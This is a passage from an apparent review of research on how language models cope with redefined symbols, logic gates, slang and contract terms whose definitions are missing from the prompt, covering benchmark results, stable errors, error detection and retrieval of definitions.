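Accuracy was slightly lower with the single tokens, so the extra tokens don't seem to be what limits this model's accuracy. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that inefficient tokenisation is not the main cause, but the evidence is thin because GPT-4o-mini is one of the weakest models in the study. Without written reasoning, it gets only about a quarter of the programs right even with ordinary symbols. A stronger model would have more room to improve.

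The scores with written reasoning also vary a lot between experiments. The same model, with the Albanian letters and K rules, scored 38% in the main results but 18.1% here, a much larger difference than any in the table.

A symbol's token can still be under-trained, like ` SolidGoldMagikarp`, even if the symbol is a single token, so the experiment tests the effect of the number of tokens but not of how well they were trained.

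### Will the program run?

A model might understand the new rules and still fail because it has to report many values without a mistake. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, therefore used a task with much shorter answers, in which the model decides whether a program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, names the rule that the program breaks.

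They started with 491 working programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty versions of each. The planted faults are a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero (`%`), and a variable that the program never declared. All the models are open ones, and this time every new symbol is a single token. These are some of the results for the simple programs with small-step rules:

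| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, direct answer | 87% | 78% | 45% |
| Ministral 3 14B, written reasoning | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, written reasoning | 97% | 78% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98% | 71% | 88% |

Across all models and both notations, the median loss was 19 points with exchanged meanings and 32 with new symbols. In PLSemanticsBench, by contrast, exchanged meanings caused the larger loss. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 3% there and now scores 71%.

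Only one of the five faults, division by zero, depends on an operator that KeywordSwap changes. The `%` sign, `break` and `continue` keep their meanings, and an undeclared variable involves no operator. A model could therefore ignore the exchange completely and still recognise the other four faults, so the result doesn't show that this model copes much better with a changed `+` when the answer is short.

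Division by zero makes up one sixth of the test, so a model that missed every case would lose about 17 points. The three models in the table that reason before they answer lose between 19 and 27 points. Marinov and colleagues also report that accuracy on this fault drops when the meanings change. After the exchange, a faulty line such as `a = (3045 / 0)` becomes `a = (3045 * 0)`, which looks harmless to anyone who reads `*` as multiplication. Across all conditions, DeepSeek-Qwen's most common mistake on the simple programs was to say that a faulty program would run. A model could therefore score 71% to 78% overall and still miss almost every case of the one fault that tests the new meaning.

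New symbols affect more of the test because they also replace `break` and `continue`. The model must learn from the rules which symbol ends a loop before it can notice that there is no loop to end. Models that answered directly did particularly badly at this, while written reasoning raised Ministral's score from 45% to 89%. This weakness is different from the tendency to fall back on a symbol's old meaning, and reasoning does help with it.

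The scoring also counts a wrong rule number as an error. For one program, DeepSeek-Qwen correctly recognised a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. Some of the losses may therefore come from looking up the wrong number in a long list.

### Redefined logic gates

Digital logic offers the same kind of clean test, because a gate's output follows from its definition. One problem in *When Models Ignore Definitions* states that *AB* means *A* + *B*, where + stands for "or", and asks for a simpler form of *AB* + *A′B*, where *A′* is "not *A*". Under the new definition, this becomes

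$$(A+B)+(A'+B)=1$$

because either *A* or "not *A*" is always true. In ordinary notation *AB* means "*A* and *B*", and the expression simplifies to *B*. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both gave *B*, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the new definition.

The study calls this error semantic override. On problems with a redefinition, two of the models scored 85.7% and Gemini scored 71.4%. Those percentages fit six and five correct answers out of seven, so one answer changes a score by 14 points. Each model answered each problem only once. Gemini's overall accuracy implies six failures on the full set of 30 problems, but the study's list of failures marks eight.

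Claude's only listed failure on a redefinition comes from a prompt that says a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which describes an AND gate. Claude rejected the description and gave the standard behaviour of NAND, and the study counts this response as semantic override.

Claude pointed out the conflict, whereas a model that silently used the usual meaning would have ignored the prompt. The prompt also reads more like a mistaken claim about NAND gates than a definition meant only for this problem, so correcting it may well be the most helpful reply.

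## Definitions the model never sees: terms in contracts

A distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as the trademarks and trade names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks to the manufacturer. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether the distributor must report another company's use of a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit. When the prompt contained the reporting clause but not the definition, the model answered incorrectly, apparently because it took "trademarks" in the usual, broader sense. With the definition in the prompt, it correctly answered that the duty covers only the listed names.

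GPT-5.6 Terra follows most definitions that a prompt states, but here the definition is in a part of the contract that the prompt leaves out, so nothing counters the model's tendency to give the word its usual meaning. The clause doesn't repeat the definition because its drafters expected readers to have the whole contract. The capital T suggests that the contract defines the word, but the model can't tell from it what the definition is.

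To study such cases, Wu and Xiao used four sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The synthetic set uses made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Wu and Xiao decided in advance whether each term would be a common word with a new meaning, an invented word, or a word with its usual meaning. The other sets come from CUAD (a public collection of 510 commercial contracts), the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange. In many gaming communities, for example, a "tank" is a player who takes hits to protect the group. The models answered each question with and without the term's definition.

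### Familiar words cause the most errors

These are the error rates on 456 synthetic questions when the models didn't have the definition:

| Type of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Common words with new meanings cause far more errors than invented words, the opposite of what we would expect if the models failed because they had rarely seen a word in training. This is probably because the lexical prior leads to a plausible wrong answer for a familiar word but not for an invented one.

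The difference between the two models supports this. GPT-6 Astra makes 72% fewer errors than DeepSeek on words with their usual meaning and half as many on invented words, but only 17% fewer on redefined common words. A stronger model can make better use of clues in the context, but there may be none when the context fits the usual meaning.

The three types of word appear in different questions, so some of the gap could be because some questions are harder than others. But short explanations based on the definitions reduced the overall error rate from 28.5% to 2.9% for DeepSeek and from 18.2% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Few of the questions were hard once the models had the missing information.

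### Slang and new words

People rarely define slang when they use it, so a model has to know the new meaning already or work it out. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) collects 2,505 English words and phrases that emerged around 2020 to 2023. When existing words had taken on new senses, models tended to define and translate them literally. An "angel shot", for example, is a code that tells a bartender a customer needs help, but one model described it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream.

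A more recent test did not find that old words with new meanings are especially hard. In *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to define Chinese internet expressions, such as the ordinary term for fish farming, which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. Sixteen models did better on existing words with new meanings than on entirely new words. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, scored 67.1% on existing words and 66.1% on new ones.

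This doesn't contradict Wu and Xiao's result. Public wikis already explained much of this slang, so the models could have learned the new senses in training, whereas Wu and Xiao invented their redefinitions for the study. Zhao and colleagues also asked about each expression on its own, with no surrounding sentence in which the old meaning seemed to fit.

To separate what models remember from what they can infer, *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) compared Korean words that appeared before each model's training data ended with words that appeared afterwards. On average, 13 commercial models correctly defined 11.1% of the later words from the word alone and 31.2% when also given one sentence that used the word. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 19.5% and 41.5%. One example therefore helps a lot, but most definitions are still wrong or incomplete.

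Kim and colleagues also asked the models how each word was formed, for instance by shortening a phrase. Giving the models the correct definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for the later words but only 3.3 for the earlier ones. They conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. But a definition also adds less information when the model has already learned the word, so we would expect a smaller gain even if the existing analysis were easy to correct.

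### The same wrong answer every time

A stable error is one that a model repeats each time it answers the question. To look for such errors, Wu and Xiao had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer 761 synthetic questions without random sampling, and it got 229 wrong. They then sampled ten more answers to each question. On 93 of the 229 questions (41%), all ten samples repeated the wrong answer. Taking the majority answer corrected 87 errors and left 142.

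Even this may overstate how much voting helps. On 61 of the 229 questions that the model first got wrong, all ten samples gave the right answer. This should almost never happen if only the randomness changed, because the first answer should be the most probable one. Any other answer then has a probability of at most 50%, so the chance of drawing it ten times in a row is less than one in 1,000. The two runs probably differed in some other way too. Without those 61 questions, voting corrected only 26 of 168 errors, or 15%.

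Even if voting can't correct these errors, disagreement between the samples or low stated confidence might reveal them. Wu and Xiao measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose that three of ten samples disagree with a wrong answer, while four right answers have 0, 1, 3 and 5 samples against them. The wrong answer looks more suspicious than two of the right ones and ties with a third, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

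| Type of word | First answer wrong | Same wrong answer ten times | Still wrong after voting | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 168 of 461 | 74 (44%) | 110 (65%) | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 40 of 158 | 12 (30%) | 23 (58%) | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Usual meaning | 21 of 142 | 7 (33%) | 9 (43%) | 0.60 | 0.64 |

(The AUROC columns use the smaller set of 456 questions.)

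For redefined common words, neither signal is clearly better than chance. Stated confidence works noticeably better for invented words, presumably because an unknown word lowers the model's confidence, while a familiar word like "trademarks" does not.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, also found stable errors in answers to general knowledge questions. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much less common, but stable errors did not. A detection method based on disagreement between samples reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for the stable ones. That drop is almost guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues selected as stable the errors on which samples did not disagree. Wu and Xiao's 0.56 is more informative, since it covers all errors on redefined words.

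Tan and colleagues suggest using a second model as a check, because different models rarely share stable errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same stable error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. Adding a probe of another model's internal vectors improved detection for all the models they tested.

A second model may help much less when a definition is missing, because it lacks the definition too. Of the synthetic questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, DeepSeek also got 78% wrong, compared with the 29% we would expect if their errors were unrelated. The 78% counts any error on the same question, so it isn't directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. Wu and Xiao also tested whether the uncertainty of a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, could warn of DeepSeek's errors. Its AUROC was 0.81 on words with their usual meaning and only 0.54 on redefined common words.

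### The source's definition and the model's own

Wu and Xiao tested whether a model could supply the missing definition itself. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash one of three texts with each of the 761 synthetic questions: the original definition, an explanation that a model had drafted from the source, or DeepSeek's own explanation of the term, which it wrote with only the general field as context.

| Text in the prompt | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers made wrong |
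|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | | |
| Original definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Explanation drafted from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| Model's own explanation | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

DeepSeek's own explanation changed many answers but corrected hardly more of them than it made wrong. This makes sense if the explanation comes from the same lexical prior that caused the errors.

Some of the gain from the other two texts may come from matching their words with those in the answer options. In 63% of the questions, the correct option shared more words with the drafted explanation than any other option. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where word matching didn't identify the correct option for any of the three texts. On these questions, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 91.1% with the original definition but fell to 54.4% with the model's own explanation, so word matching doesn't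 account for the main result.

Asking a model to check a definition may not be reliable either. Ejaz (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested models on definitions from an international standard. Most of the models detected falsified definitions well but also rejected many correct ones.

### Contracts are messier

The original definition helped much less in Wu and Xiao's main contract test, where it raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on 1,500 questions from 78.7% to 84.0%. It fixed 163 of the 320 errors but made 83 right answers wrong. Wu and Xiao deliberately included many difficult questions in this sample, which they identified with a small model that had the answer key. They estimate an error rate of 13.2% without definitions across all 6,529 contract questions.

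Some definitions aren't enough by themselves. One of the questions depends on an exhibit removed from the public copy of the contract. Definitions also consist of ordinary words, which may themselves need interpreting. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 138 insurance disputes. In one, the policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and the model has to decide whether a satellite navigation system is an accessory. Small changes to the format of the question could reverse the answers of the 15 models tested, and the answers agreed at best moderately with people's judgements. Those models are now old, but the difficulty remains even when the prompt contains the definition.

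On a separate set of 671 contract questions, which Wu and Xiao tied more closely to the definitions, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% when the model was given the definitions in their original wording, and to 90.3% when it was given a drafted explanation. How much a definition helps therefore depends heavily on whether answering the question requires it, and a paraphrase can lose details that matter.

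The answer keys are also uncertain, because models drafted them. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both models supported the answer key on 18 synthetic questions and 13 contract questions, but on only 3 from Reddit and 5 from the exchange. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 of these questions, mostly disputed ones, and judged 14 invalid or impossible to answer from the available source, including one whose options were only the letters A to D.

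Removing those 14 questions barely changed the results, but that is only weak reassurance because thousands of questions remain unchecked. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time is marked wrong every time, which looks just like a stable error. Wrong keys could also make different models appear to share errors. For 94% of the exchange questions on which GPT-6 Astra was marked wrong, at least one of two other models was also marked wrong, and faulty keys may explain part of that overlap. Faulty keys are much less of a concern for the synthetic questions, where DeepSeek agreed with the key 96.6% of the time once it had the definition.

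Even the trademark example is debatable. Trademark law can protect a listed name against confusingly similar ones, so a lawyer might argue that the other company's name is an unauthorised use of a listed trademark.

It is also unclear how often missing definitions matter in everyday work. *ConReader* (2022) found definitions in 355 of the 510 CUAD contracts and reported that they helped an older model find relevant clauses. In Wu and Xiao's test of a similar task, adding definitions changed the score by at most 0.3 points. Finding a clause usually doesn't require deciding whether a particular case falls under a defined term, which is what Wu and Xiao's own questions test.

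### Getting the definition into the prompt

Many systems that answer questions about long documents use retrieval, which means they split the documents into passages and give the model only those that best match the question. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, the selected passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. A question about reporting a similar name closely matches the reporting clause but has much less in common with a definition that refers to an exhibit. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) describes the same problem in privacy policies, where an exception may depend on a definition that appears much earlier.

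When retrieval misses a contract's definition of a term, the term's usual meaning often still leads to the right answer, so *StrucChunk* (2026) goes too far in claiming that no model can answer correctly without the relevant provision. On 1,200 contract questions, Wu and Xiao measured 82.1% accuracy with retrieval alone and 88.2% when they added the definition of every defined term that the system detected. This method does not depend on the model detecting that something is missing.

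Some systems look up terms before they search. *Golden-Retriever* (2024) checks a dictionary of company jargon, and *Telco-oRAG* (2025) adds standard telecommunications definitions to the user's question. Both do this mainly to find better passages. A general dictionary would not contain the meaning of "Trademarks" in one particular agreement, so for contracts the definitions have to come from the document itself. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) does this for regulations. Its software extracts definitions word for word, stores each with its source clause, and shows every definition of a term that a regulation defines more than once.

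A model could also reply that the answer depends on how the contract defines "Trademarks". Wu and Xiao's multiple-choice questions didn't allow this, so their error rates may be higher than they would be in a conversation. However, the older *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the retrieved text was insufficient. Telling a model to use only the supplied text may not help, because an answer based on the usual meaning of "trademarks" appears to follow from the reporting clause.
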